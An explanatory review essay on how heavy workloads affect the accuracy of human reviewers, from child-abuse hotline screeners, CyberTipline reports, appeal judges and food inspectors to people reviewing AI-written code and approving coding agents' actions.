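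Suh (2025), in *Child Protection in Response to Public Health Crises*, examined the effects of surges in maltreatment reports. In 2010 the maker of OxyContin, an opioid painkiller, made its pills harder to crush and misuse. Many users switched to heroin, and places where OxyContin misuse had been common suffered most. In counties one standard deviation more exposed to the change, reports per child rose by 11% at first and by 23% in later years.

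Agencies didn't place a larger share of the reported children in foster care, even though the children's homes had probably become more dangerous. The number of children per 1,000 reports whom agencies left at home and later investigated again rose by 4% at first and then by 10%. Administrative spending on foster care, which pays for caseworkers and their training, fell by 15% per report.

Missed cases can increase without investigations getting worse. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 reported children need a foster placement and the agency misses 20 of them. If the number who need one rises to 110 and investigators are just as good as before, they will miss 22, an increase of 10%. But they would also place 88 children instead of 80, and Suh found no such rise in placements. It therefore seems that investigators either demanded more evidence before placing a child or overlooked more of the danger.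 The data can't show which, and a second investigation doesn't prove that the first decision was wrong.

### Ten extra minutes per report in Illinois

None of these studies gave screeners an extra duty and then measured whether they screened less well. The closest real case is the Illinois hotline, which added a duty, but none of the studies here reports how this affected accuracy. For *Child Abuse and Neglect Hotline Review* (2019), Fuller and Lee interviewed staff, listened to calls and analysed the hotline's records.

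Since October 2016, Illinois screeners have had to search two databases for every person named in a report and include the dates of any earlier cases in their account of the call. A team that the state formed to speed up the hotline calculated that this added an average of 10 minutes to each report, and screeners gave the same estimate. The department's inspector general had recommended the rule. Much of the work is redundant because the investigator has to search the family's history again. In 2018 the team proposed that screeners note only whether a family had a history, but the department didn't adopt the proposal.

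The ten minutes that the new search adds to each report are a lot in this job. The hotline expects screeners to complete 1.9 reports an hour, which leaves less than 32 minutes for each, and they already spend 10 to 15 of those minutes on the phone. A screener who takes 32 minutes per report with the search could handle almost 50% more reports without it. Most of the screeners Fuller and Lee interviewed considered the target unrealistic, and few met it.

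The most visible effect of a slow hotline is that callers can't get through. When no screener is free, a staff member takes a message and a screener calls back later. The average wait for a call back rose from 51 minutes in the 2015 fiscal year to 103 in 2016 and 214 in 2017, when the rule took effect. The share of calls that screeners answered straight away had also dropped from 54% to 39% before the rule existed. The extra search probably worsened delays that had already begun.

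A delay can also turn into a missed report. A screener who calls back and reaches voicemail leaves a message and closes the request, so the caller has to start again. Callers who give up at that point are missing from any check of how well screeners judge reports. The hotline does protect the most urgent calls, and screeners returned 92% of emergency messages within an hour.

A heavy workload doesn't always make screeners stricter. In Illinois, as waits grew longer, the share of completed calls that screeners accepted as reports of abuse or neglect rose from 36% in the 2015 fiscal year to 48% in 2019. The calls may have become more serious, but accepting a report could also save a busy screener time. Rejecting a report from a professional such as a teacher always required a supervisor's approval, whereas accepting one often didn't. On evening and night shifts, screeners could wait up to 45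 minutes for approval and couldn't take another call in the meantime. In Allegheny County, by contrast, a busy agency had reason to reject more reports.

In August 2019 the department dropped the approval requirement for most accepted reports but kept it for rejected ones. This should shorten the waits overall, but it also makes accepting a doubtful report even easier compared with rejecting it.

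Overtime may have affected accuracy too. One screener told Fuller and Lee that she had never had a report returned for mistakes until a month when she worked 13 or 14 overtime shifts. She then had two returned within two days, in a week when she estimated she had worked about 75 hours. This is one person's recollection, but the hotline collects better evidence. Supervisors regularly score a randomly chosen report from each screener, partly on whether the screener classified it correctly. With about 100 screeners, monthly evaluations would produce roughly 1,200 scored reports a year, enough to look for a change in accuracy after a new rule.

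## Content moderators, inspectors and appeal judges under heavy load

Most reports of child sexual abuse online come from technology companies, whose software often finds the material before anyone has looked at it. US companies must by law report any such material they find to the CyberTipline, a national reporting system run by the nonprofit National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC tries to identify the offender and the victim, then sends the report to the police.

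A report can therefore pass through three checks. A content moderator at the company decides whether the material the software flagged is illegal. An NCMEC analyst looks for enough detail to trace someone, and a police officer decides whether to investigate. If the company skips the moderator's check, the analyst or the officer has to do that work.

### Reports that arrive unchecked

The time a moderator needs to check a flagged item depends on what the software was looking for. Meta's *Measures We've Put in Place to Fight Child Exploitation* (2026) describes two tools. One has compared photos and videos with known abuse images since 2011, and a moderator can probably confirm most of its matches quickly. The other, a new language model, looks for advertisements that seem harmless but may lead people to illegal material elsewhere. A moderator checking one of these ads has to find out where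 it leads and judge what the advertiser meant. Counting flagged items would miss this difference in workload.

According to Arab48's *تقارير الذكاء الاصطناعي من "ميتا" تربك تحقيقات استغلال الأطفال* (2026), human reviewers at Meta check only some of what its systems flag before the company reports it. US police officers complain that many of the reports are useless, either because they describe nothing criminal or because they suggest a crime but lack the image or message officers need to pursue it. Some of these complaints came up in the trial of New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta, so the officers may not be neutral. Meta rejects the state's claims and points out that the Justice Department has praised its quick cooperation.

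A police commander in North Carolina similarly complains that his team spends much of its time on cases that any human reviewer would immediately see are not crimes. *La IA multiplicó el abuso sexual infantil online*, Urgente24's summary of a Bloomberg investigation, gives his example of teenagers who trade crude insults while playing a video game, which software reports as a sexual approach to a minor. If he is right, a moderator who spent a few seconds checking such a report would save the police much more time.

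Skipping the moderator's check can also create legal work, because investigators may need an extra warrant to open a report that nobody at the company has reviewed. The Independent's *Report urges fixes to online child exploitation CyberTipline* adds that NCMEC's staff stopped vetting some files because of court decisions.

Some officers suspect that companies report more because a recent US law widened their duties and raised the penalties for failing to report. A company that fears a fine for staying silent but faces no penalty for a false alarm has good reason to lower its threshold for reporting, which leaves the police with more false alarms to handle. Reporting is the easier choice for the company, unlike for the physician who signs a doubtful note to avoid writing an incident report.

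### What the report counts can show

NCMEC marks some reports as "informational", for example because they contain too little detail or an image that people have already reported many times. Global Child Exploitation Policy's *Briefly* gives the figures for four years, and the last column of the table is calculated from them.

| Year | Informational share | Informational reports | Other reports |
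|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 11 million | about 19 million |
| 2022 | 51% | 15 million | about 14 million |
| 2023 | 50% | 18 million | about 18 million |
| 2024 | 22% | 4.6 million | about 16 million |

The informational share of reports more than halved in 2024, but Global Child Exploitation Policy cautions that better reports from companies explain only part of the change. The number of other reports also fell slightly, and NCMEC seems to have changed how it counts. América TeVé's *Medidas de compañías tecnológicas dificultan lucha contra extorsión sexual de adolescentes* cites NCMEC for a 19% fall in reports in 2024, partly because encryption stops companies from seeing messages, although the raw totals fell by 43%, from 36 million to 20.5 million.

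National totals also don't reliably show how busy an officer is. Reports from Meta's platforms fell from 13.8 million in 2024 to nearly 11 million in 2025, but one officer told Arab48 that the number reaching his department doubled over the same period. North Carolina's number nearly doubled in a year, to more than 52,000. About 92% of the reports in 2023 involved other countries, so US police can receive more reports even when the total falls.

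At ten minutes each, sorting 52,000 reports would take about 8,700 hours, or roughly a year's work for five people. Some reports take much longer. Investigators in Minnesota can spend hours trying to tell whether a picture shows a real child or was made by an AI image generator, and the agent in charge says they have had the same resources for ten years. The number of reports that involve AI is also uncertain. Urgente24 gives more than 1.5 million for 2025, while IBTimes UK's *AI-Linked Child Sexual Abuse Reports Explode by More Than 8,400%* (2026) cites a research institute's count of more than 400,000.

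A rise in the number of reports doesn't prove that anyone is checking less carefully. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024) found that CyberTipline reports had grown steadily over a decade, largely because social media had more users. It also found that only about half of the companies it examined publish meaningful and reasonably accurate figures, so outsiders can't rely on the companies' data. Techdirt cites estimates that 5% to 7.6% of US reports lead to an arrest, but even an accurate report may not lead to one if the police can't identify a suspect.

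The most direct evidence about missed cases comes from Stanford Internet Observatory interviews with 66 people at companies, NCMEC, police agencies and civil society groups. The resulting report, *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*, attributes the reporting system's problems to low-quality reports, NCMEC's slow technical progress and legal constraints. In Lawfare, the researchers write that officers believe they lose time on reports that turn out to be minor and overlook others that look minor but could reveal a child in continuing danger.

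Officers can't know what they missed in reports they never investigated, so this belief is partly a guess. But it fits a weakness in Bartolucci and Vivo's model of triage, which assumes that a glance gives a fair idea of the risk. Suppose an officer receives 100 reports a day, 10 of them serious, and has just enough time to read them all. Then another 100 start to arrive each day, all harmless. If she can't tell them apart without reading them and picks 100 at random, she will read only about five of the ten serious ones, even though she reads each report as carefully as before. If she could dismiss the harmless ones in a few seconds, she would still have time to read almost all the serious ones.

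Better sorting tools can make a heavy load easier to handle. NCMEC once received a million reports in one day, about ten times the daily average for 2023, because a meme was spreading on several platforms. Staff needed weeks to clear the backlog, and did so by making it easier to group the images.

These figures count incoming reports. They don't measure how many items a moderator has to clear in a shift, how long moderators spend on each, or whether a second review would change the decision, so they don't isolate the effect of workload on accuracy.

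### Appeal judges during a surge of immigration cases

US appeals courts offer a much better test, although the rulings they check come from people rather than machines. They review trial judges' rulings and reverse those they find wrong. In *Lightened Scrutiny*, Huang (2011) found a period when the workload of two of these courts jumped for a reason unrelated to most of the rulings they were checking.

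After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US attorney general promised to clear a backlog of 56,000 immigration cases. From March 2002, the immigration appeals board let a single member decide most cases, often without giving reasons. The board doubled its output, and a larger share of the people who lost took their cases to the federal appeals courts. Most of these cases went to the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, and the Ninth, which covers California and other western states. The caseload of each rose by more than 40%, while caseloads in the other circuits rose far less.

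Huang excluded the immigration cases and studied civil appeals, such as disputes over contracts, copyright and civil rights. From 1999 to 2001, the Second Circuit reversed about 10% of these appeals and the Ninth about 13%, counting partial reversals and cases sent back to the trial court. Three years into the surge, both rates were about four percentage points lower than Huang would have expected without it. About 40 of every 1,000 civil appeals now failed when they would once have succeeded at least in part.

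The judges' surge of extra work was close to an added duty. It came on top of their civil cases, Congress created no new judgeships, and the staffing budget barely grew. A surge in civil appeals would have been harder to interpret, because the new appeals might have been weaker, which would have reduced reversals even if the judges were just as careful. The main difference from a form or a survey is that the extra work consisted of appeals, so it resembled a second queue.

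Something other than workload could have lowered the reversal rate, though weaker civil appeals seem an unlikely cause. The number filed followed the same gentle decline as in the other circuits, and reversals still fell when Huang left out appeals by people without lawyers. Reversals also fell in cases that did not involve the federal government, so the result doesn't depend on government lawyers being busy with immigration work. The shock of the attacks may have disrupted the court in New York, but it also seems an unlikely cause, because the Ninth Circuit is on the other side of the country and the decline grew over time instead of fading.

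The change in the reversal rate is hard to attribute to the politics of new judges. President George W. Bush appointed judges to the neighbouring Third Circuit at about the same pace as to the Second, but reversals there held steady. In an earlier crisis, five of the Second Circuit's 13 seats were vacant by the spring of 1998, which left more work for the remaining judges. Reversals dropped, then recovered once the Senate had filled four of the seats. Both the departures and the new appointments raised the share of judges appointed by Democratic presidents, so politics can't easily explain a fall followed by a rise.

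The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Huang reports standard errors of about one percentage point, but only two circuits had the surge, and standard errors based on so few affected groups tend to be too small. Reversals also seem to have been rising in the two circuits before the surge. If they would have kept rising without the surge, the effect was more than five points. Huang warns against applying the estimate to other increases in workload, partly because cases differ in how many hours they take.

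The court records don't identify individual judges, so they can't show how the change came about. Judges may have reversed fewer rulings partly because reversing takes more work than affirming. Huang quotes an appeals judge, Ruggero Aldisert, who warned that courts affirm some rulings because a reversal requires a time-consuming opinion. Staff may also have passed less information to the judges. The reversal rate is a share of all the appeals that ended, so it would also have fallen if the courts had dismissed more appeals before any judge considered whether the ruling was right.

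Reversing fewer rulings may even have been wise. Appeal judges can improve on trial judges' decisions mainly because they have more time to think, and a surge in cases takes away some of that time. Huang argues that making an overloaded court review rulings more closely could introduce errors instead of correcting them. Richard Posner, an appeals judge who had once suspected that growing caseloads left more errors uncorrected, later wrote that he had no impression that quality had fallen. But this sort of change is hard for judges to notice in their own court, because they can keep quoting the same standard of review while applying it more leniently. The people who lost at trial don't seem to have noticed either, since they kept filing appeals at much the same rate.

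### Food-safety inspectors late in the day

The courts' surge lasted for years, but a reviewer's load can also build up within a day. In the United States, local health departments inspect restaurants and other food businesses for hygiene violations. Ibanez and Toffel (2017), in *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, found that each successive inspection in an inspector's day produced 3.15% fewer citations. Inspections that might run past the inspector's usual finishing time produced 5.07% fewer.

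These effects are small for any one visit. In *Online Supplement to How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, Ibanez and Toffel report an average of 2.42 violations per inspection across 12,017 inspections. An inspector at risk of finishing late would therefore cite about one fewer violation in every eight inspections. If the 3.15% drop compounds with each inspection, the fourth of the day would yield about 9% fewer citations than the first. But inspectors made only one or two visits on most days, and a visit took about an hour.

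Those percentages come from a working paper. The version published in 2020, *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, measured earlier inspections by the time the inspector had spent on them instead of by their number. It likewise found that inspectors issued fewer citations later in the day and when an inspection might prolong their shift.

Ibanez and Toffel tested whether inspectors were leaving the cleaner places until last and concluded that this did not explain the drop in violations. They also adjusted for the inspector's experience, whether the inspector had been to the business before, how many inspections the business had already had and the time of day. These adjustments matter a great deal. In the raw data, the number of violations has almost no correlation (0.01) with how long the inspector had already spent on inspections that day, so a simple comparison of morning and afternoon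 averages could easily have missed the drop.

Advance warning is a harder problem. A restaurant owner who hears in the morning that an inspector is in the area can clean up before the afternoon, and the inspector would then be right to cite fewer violations. Comparing each restaurant only with its own past results wouldn't solve this, because the same restaurant could be forewarned on one visit and surprised on the next.

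Another result from the same study suggests that inspectors' own strictness changes during the day. For each violation they found at one business, they cited 1.51% more violations at the next. If a harsh inspection had prompted the neighbours to clean up, the next business should have had fewer. Nearby businesses might share a problem such as rats, but inspectors' strictness also seems to depend on what they have just seen. They became stricter after visiting a business that had got worse, but not more lenient after one that had improved.

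In their published paper, Ibanez and Toffel estimate that inspectors would cite 11% more violations if health departments removed the effects of the daily schedule and also doubled the extra strictness that follows a bad inspection, so the figure does not measure the effect of tiredness alone. They estimate that this would cut hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 44% nationwide, or by 22% if the newly cited violations matter half as much. Both admissions estimates rely on a study of Los Angeles, where hygiene scores rose and admissions fell after restaurants had to display their grades. Displaying grades gives restaurants a reason to clean up that a longer inspection report may not, so the admissions estimates deserve little weight.

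A heavy load seems more likely to push reviewers towards whichever decision takes less work than simply to make them object less. Ibanez and Toffel cite a study of eight judges who refused parole more often as they made more decisions, though less so after a food break. Other researchers dispute that fatigue was the cause, because the order of the cases may not have been random. Refusing parole may be easier for a judge because it keeps things as they are, while an inspector saves effort by writing nothing down. The Illinois hotline screeners, who needed a supervisor's approval to reject some reports, accepted more as waits grew.

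### Missed errors and withheld objections

Nobody knows how many of the civil rulings were wrong, so Huang's results can't be converted into a miss rate or a d'. The table shows why this matters, using invented figures in which 100 of every 1,000 rulings are wrong. It gives two ways reversals could fall from 100 to 62, about the size of the drop in the Second Circuit.

| Situation | Wrong rulings reversed, out of 100 | Sound rulings reversed, out of 900 | Total reversals | Mistaken decisions | d' |
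|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the surge | 80 | 20 | 100 | 40 | 2.85 |
| Higher threshold | 58 | 4 | 62 | 46 | 2.82 |
| Worse detection | 42 | 20 | 62 | 78 | 1.81 |

If the court raises its threshold, it leaves 22 more wrong rulings in place but mistakenly reverses 16 fewer sound ones, so it makes only six more mistakes. If it gets worse at detecting errors instead, its mistakes nearly double. Huang's findings fit both explanations equally well, so they are evidence that the courts objected less, but not that they became worse at recognising errors. The patent study could go further because decisions by foreign offices provided an outside check on the examiners.

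The food inspections are better evidence of missed errors. A refrigerator that is too warm is a violation whether or not the inspector records it, and inspectors probably don't invent many violations. If the businesses visited late in the day were no cleaner than those visited earlier, most of the missing citations must have been for real violations.

However, a count of citations can't distinguish an inspector who misses a warm refrigerator by not opening it from one who measures the temperature and decides that a small breach isn't worth the paperwork. Ibanez and Toffel expect tiredness to affect every step from looking around to documenting a violation. Both inspectors leave the violation unrecorded, but only the first has checked less thoroughly. A shorter form might help the inspector who skips the paperwork, while the one who doesn't open the refrigerator needs more time or fewer visits.

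The CyberTipline interviews suggest that the main problem is poor choices about which reports to investigate. Reading each report more carefully would do little to fix this and could leave even more reports unread. Officers would benefit more from reports with enough detail to show which ones are urgent.

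## People reviewing AI-written code and other AI work under heavy load

A *pull request* is a programmer's proposal to change a shared program. A colleague reviews it by reading the change, commenting on anything that looks wrong, and either approving it or sending it back. Software companies can look up which changes a reviewer checked, when, and whether the reviewer wrote anything.

AI coding tools let programmers submit many more pull requests, so reviewers, who are usually programmers themselves, have more to check in the same working day.

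### A company that tripled its pull requests

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes). In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests merged into the program per engineer. The company paid for AI coding tools and put no limit on their use.

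By April 2026 the average developer was submitting about twice as many requests as in early 2025. There were also more developers, so the total number of requests was 3.1 times as high. The number of reviewers grew only by a factor of 1.5, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled.

The share of requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%, while the share approved without one stayed at around half. The share that an AI reviewer had commented on or checked rose from about 19% to about 84%.

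Falling shares can be misleading when the total is growing, so the table converts them into numbers of requests for every 100 the company handled at the start.

| Human review | Share at the start | Share at the end | Requests at the start | Requests at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
| Silent approval only | 50% | 47% | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |

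The number of requests with a human comment therefore probably rose by about two thirds. This estimate assumes that the starting shares cover the same months as the starting volume, January to April 2025. Using the highest share of commented reviews before the announcement, about 48% of merged requests, still gives a rise of roughly a third.

The median reviewer commented on about three requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. The number of requests that no person commented on quadrupled, from 61 to 245, and the median length of a request rose from 35 changed lines to 61. Reviewers seem to have commented about as much as before, but spread their comments over far more code.

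People may leave fewer comments per request even when they read just as carefully, because an AI reviewer may have already pointed out the small mistakes. Late in the period, the company also began sending some requests through AI review and automatic approval, so part of the drop in human review was due to the company's decision rather than a lapse by its reviewers.

Trust in AI doesn't seem to be the main reason for the drop. He and colleagues compared requests that the company had labelled as AI-written with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the announcement, the AI-written requests were just as likely to get a human review, received about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to a final decision. If reviewers had been approving code with less scrutiny because an AI wrote it, they should have left fewer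 comments and decided faster. However, the comparison can't account for every difference in how complex the changes were.

Waiting times show that the company coped by letting more requests skip careful review, not by doing that review faster. In 2025, the cutoff for the slowest tenth of merged requests rose to about 66 hours from the first piece of work to the merge, then fell in 2026. For requests with a human comment, the cutoff peaked at about 114 hours and then stayed around 73, compared with about 63 before the rush. Skipping careful review was the most damaging choice in the earlier 60-item example, though a company can limit the damage by choosing low-risk changes to skip it.

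### Whether more faulty code got through

He et al. found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. One measure was how often developers reverted changes, meaning they undid them after merging. Reverts fell slightly as a share of all requests. At the level of AI use in April 2026, a developer made about 1.4 times as many reverts as before adopting AI, but 1.8 times as many requests overall.

The other measure was whether authors soon had to repair their own work. Within a week of merging an AI-written request, authors were about five percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the code base than after other requests, but they were also about five points more likely to open a request for a new feature. The two effects differed by only 0.3 points after a week and 0.6 after two, and either difference could easily be due to chance. Authors were therefore more active in general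 after merging AI-written code, with no clear additional increase in repairs.

These results can't rule out harm, as He and colleagues acknowledge. Both measures miss faults that nobody has found yet, failures in live systems, and code that will be hard to maintain. The company may also have used AI for safer changes. The share of reverts tends to shrink while the number of requests is growing, because reverts often undo changes from earlier months, when there were fewer requests. Faults may also take longer to notice and undo when fewer people have read the code.

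Requests that fixed bugs grew 2.6 times per developer, faster than requests overall. Developers may have used AI to fix old bugs they had never had time for, or they may have been fixing new bugs in AI-written code. The data don't show which, because they don't link fixes to the changes that introduced the bugs.

The revert rate could have stayed flat because the lost human reviews had caught few serious errors, because AI reviewers caught the errors humans would have caught, or because missed errors take longer than a few months to appear. A company would need to plant errors, or review a random sample of approved requests a second time, to distinguish between these explanations.

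### Open-source projects and the problem of who counts as a reviewer

In *On Autopilot?* (2026), Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues compared three kinds of request in the same set of public software projects: those an AI agent submitted from its own account, those a person submitted with an agent's help, and those people wrote without an agent.

Among merged requests from a person working with an agent, 79.0% had no review or comment from anyone else, compared with 19.8% of those that people wrote alone. Only 1.3% of requests from agents' own accounts closed without a review or comment.

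People seem to check an agent's work much more often when no person has vouched for it, and hardly at all when a colleague's name is attached, but part of this gap may come from how researchers count reviews. When an agent submits code from its own account, the developer who assigned the task can check it and count as an outside reviewer. If she submits the same code under her own name, the same check counts as an author reading her own work.

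In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that agent-written code gets either more or less independent review than human-written code, depending on whether the developer who set the agent to work counts as an independent reviewer. In their sample of public projects, that developer was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent-written requests. The comparable figure for human-written requests was 21.5%.

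The kind of work could also explain part of the gap. Gao and colleagues suspect that people use agents for easy tasks, which need less discussion. They found the least review among people who had written none of the project's existing code, though one might expect this group to get the most. When an agent had helped, about 87% of the group's merged requests had no outside review, and they took an average of about four hours to merge. Some of these people may have been established members using another username, which the researchers did not check.

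The lack of review may also have been temporary. Agarwal and colleagues followed projects over time and found that in mid-2025, more than half of merged agent-written requests had no human review. By early 2026, the share had fallen towards 14%, about the same as for human-written requests. Developers may have been curious or careless at first and later begun to treat agents' code like any other code.

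*3100 Opinions* discusses work by Yu and colleagues, who found the opposite among individual reviewers. As people reviewed more agent-written code, they approved more of it and commented less. The two findings are compatible if more agent-written requests now get a reviewer but each reviewer gradually becomes less demanding. The difference between them may also be due to different projects and ways of counting.

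Agarwal and colleagues responded to these conflicts by building a theory from what programmers had written publicly. They had language models sort passages from 3,100 articles and Reddit threads, then worked out by hand how 26 factors such as reviewer skill and workload might affect one another. They concluded that whether AI makes review better or worse depends on the team's expertise and how it organises its reviews. Future studies still need to test this theory, which is based on accounts from people who chose to write about the subject.

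In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code and that people were writing fewer review comments per line. Automated accounts with large output received far fewer comments per line than other accounts.

Comments per line can fall even when people discuss each change as much as before. Two comments come to 5.7 per 100 lines on a 35-line change but only 3.3 on a 61-line change, a fall of more than 40%. The two lengths are medians from He and colleagues' company. If the extra lines only reflect a wordier style, little may have been lost, but if they add functionality, the same two comments are a less thorough check.

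None of these comparisons shows what an individual reviewer does on a busier day. The company records come closer because they include the load per reviewer, but the load, the AI tools and the approval rules all changed around the same time.

### What reviewers say about their own checks

Surveys can at least show whether reviewers think they are reading less carefully. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company, most of whom had heavy review loads, and then surveyed 2,590 others in July and August 2026. The table gives some of the answers. The last two columns cover only people who had reviewed code before AI tools arrived, and the remaining answers were neutral.

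| What reviewers experienced | At least half the time | More often than before AI | Less often than before AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A change that was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| Pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| A less thorough review than they wanted to do | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| Code that was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| A merge before they could give a review they wanted to give | 15% | 19% | 14% |

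The first four increases are unlikely to be due to chance, but the last one could be. So reviewers at this company mostly report less thorough reviews rather than more missed ones, while records from the company He and colleagues studied show a large rise in requests that no person reviewed.

These answers depend on memory and on each person's idea of a thorough review. About 9% of the people invited took part, and developers with complaints may have been more likely to respond. The survey could also understate the problem, because reviewers don't always know when they have missed something.

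Some of the change may be deliberate. In the same survey, 71% agreed that their reviews had shifted towards questions such as what a code change is for and whether its design makes sense, while 14% disagreed. A reviewer might spend ten minutes asking whether a feature should exist and skip the details that automated tests cover. Whether that review is less thorough depends on what those tests and the AI reviewer catch.

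When asked what they now did more than before, 57% of reviewers said they were more selective about what they looked at within a request. Reviewers also reported sorting their queue by importance or by where they could help most (40%) and using the risk of a change to decide how closely to read it (36%).

This is roughly what Bartolucci and Vivo's model of triage predicts, but the interviews by Newman and colleagues suggest why triage may work badly. Reviewers used to judge risk partly by who wrote the code. A request from an experienced colleague with a good record needed only a light check. Now reviewers often can't tell how much of the code that colleague wrote or even read, and one interviewee said every request needs as much scrutiny as an intern's work.

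The survey's most popular remedy was to make authors check their own work before asking for a review. About 41% had used this or seen it used, and 27% ranked it among the two most helpful measures. It moves some of the checking back to the person who saved time by using AI. Newman and colleagues asked whether people found it helpful but did not measure whether fewer errors got through.

Some reviewers decide whether a request deserves any effort before they read it. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 people with code-review experience in 31 countries. Respondents did not reject AI-written requests on principle, but they wanted a clear purpose, a limited scope, evidence of testing, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code. Without these, they were more likely to postpone the request, pass it on or reject it.

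Rahman and colleagues also cite a study by Afroz and others of 294 open-source projects under growing pressure from AI-generated contributions. The share of requests accepted from one-time contributors was about 18% lower than the researchers would otherwise have expected, so overload doesn't always lead to easy approvals. A volunteer can close a stranger's request with little explanation, while an employee who rejects a colleague's work has to justify the decision to someone who is waiting for it. The effect of overload depends partly on which decision takes less work, as it does for hotline screeners and parole judges.

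### Whether an AI reviewer lightens the load

An obvious response to too much AI-written code is to have an AI check it first. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) examines what happened after GitHub, the largest site for open-source software, introduced an AI reviewer in February 2025. The tool comments on a proposed change and suggests improvements, but a person still decides whether to merge it.

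Projects that adopted the AI reviewer received many more requests at first, and their maintainers had more reviewing to do. Later, people submitted fewer requests, but automated accounts kept submitting more. Requests from people got through review faster than before, while those from automated accounts took longer.

Xu and colleagues had expected the extra submissions. A contributor who gets instant feedback has less reason to hesitate before submitting a change, and each new request still needs a human decision. A tool that saves five minutes on each of 20 requests saves 100 minutes, but if it also leads to ten more requests that take 15 minutes each, the reviewer spends 50 more minutes on reviews than before.

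The study provides only limited evidence about AI-written code. Most of the automated accounts followed fixed rules, for example to update a program's components, and AI agents accounted for only 1.7% of requests. Teams that expected their projects to grow may also have been the most eager to adopt the AI reviewer, in which case some of the extra requests would have arrived without it.

The survey by Newman and colleagues also gives little evidence that AI review solves the problem of volume. Developers who used AI to review code reported slightly more difficulty keeping up, probably because people with too much to review are more likely to try it. Yet 78% of respondents thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68% thought it had made their reviews faster. Developers can review code faster and still struggle to keep up if they have more reviews to do.

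An AI reviewer also gives people something else to check. Of the developers who answered, 54% said the AI's comments missed important issues at least half the time. After relying on AI, 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was not good enough. An overloaded reviewer may approve a change because the AI reported no problems, which works only if the AI finds the kinds of error the person would have found.

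### Approving what an agent does

AI agents also create a faster kind of review. A coding agent may ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. The user may get dozens of these requests in an afternoon, each one interrupting other work.

The share of requests that users approve is a poor measure of how carefully they read them. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests in a week and only one is harmful. A user who reads every request and judges each correctly will approve 99.5%, while one who always clicks "yes" will approve 100%, so the two can be distinguished only by how they respond to harmful requests.

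The interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues suggest how such approvals become automatic. One person said that a long exchange with an agent could consist mostly of "yes", "no" and complaints that something hadn't worked. Users described approving commands without examining them. Under time pressure, they cared more about finishing the task than about how the agent had done it, and one knowingly accepted lower quality.

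The programming experiment that followed didn't vary time pressure, but its records show where a check can fail. Participants made 71 usable attempts at tasks with a hidden defect that the automatic tests didn't catch, and they fixed the defect in 28 of them (39%). The table tracks these attempts through the stages of a successful check.

| Stage reached | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Received code with a hidden defect | 71 |
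| Did some checking beyond the compulsory test | 65 |
| Checked a risk that was relevant to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

In the other two successful attempts, people found the defect without a targeted test. People made at least one extra check in 92% of attempts, but many of those checks only repeated the example in the instructions or asked the agent to look over its own work. A manager who only counted extra checks might therefore think oversight was better than it was.

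Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. This fits the idea that hurrying causes misses, but participants who found a defect also needed time to repair it. The difference therefore overstates how much an extra five minutes would help someone who had noticed nothing.

A recent failure may make people check better for a short time. When a hidden defect came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 attempts. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. The second group had only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat this as a hint. If the effect is real, a user who sees a long run of successful actions could quickly lose the extra care prompted by an earlier failure.

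Some people at companies that develop AI now supervise far more work than they read. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code anymore. They also note that Anthropic describes its AI, Claude, as leading a piece of work when Claude completes most of it and a person supervises, corrects and approves the result. A person can supervise, correct and approve code without understanding it.

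Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors test understanding directly by picking a piece of work and asking the people responsible to explain it without help from an AI. If they couldn't, development of that piece would stop until they could. An audit would be harder to satisfy with a quick click than a request for approval, but preparing for one also takes time. Bodkin and colleagues argue that auditing only a sample would keep the burden modest, though even that could add to the work of a team already behind on its reviews.

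### Experts who check AI-written documents

*‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, a comment article by Tate and Yang, describes a similar imbalance for reviewers of ordinary office documents. It draws on an industry panel that Tate and Yang held for business students in New Zealand. Someone with little knowledge of a subject can now use AI to produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, which an expert then has to spend hours correcting and rewriting.

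Tate and Yang say that a document's author used to do about 80% of the work and the reviewer 20%, and that these shares have now reversed. The reversal alone doesn't show that reviewing has become four times as hard, because the reviewer's share also rises when writing takes less time. Suppose a report once took eight hours to write and two to review. If AI cuts the writing to half an hour and the review still takes two hours, the reviewer now does 80% of the work.

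The expert's load can still grow a lot, because each author can now produce many more reports. At the old pace, an author wrote one report in an eight-hour day, and the expert took two hours to review it. At half an hour per report, the same author could write 16 a day, which would take 32 hours to review. Authors probably won't write that many, but even three a day would take the expert six hours. If the AI-written reports also contain more errors, as the panel's account suggests, each one will take longer to review.

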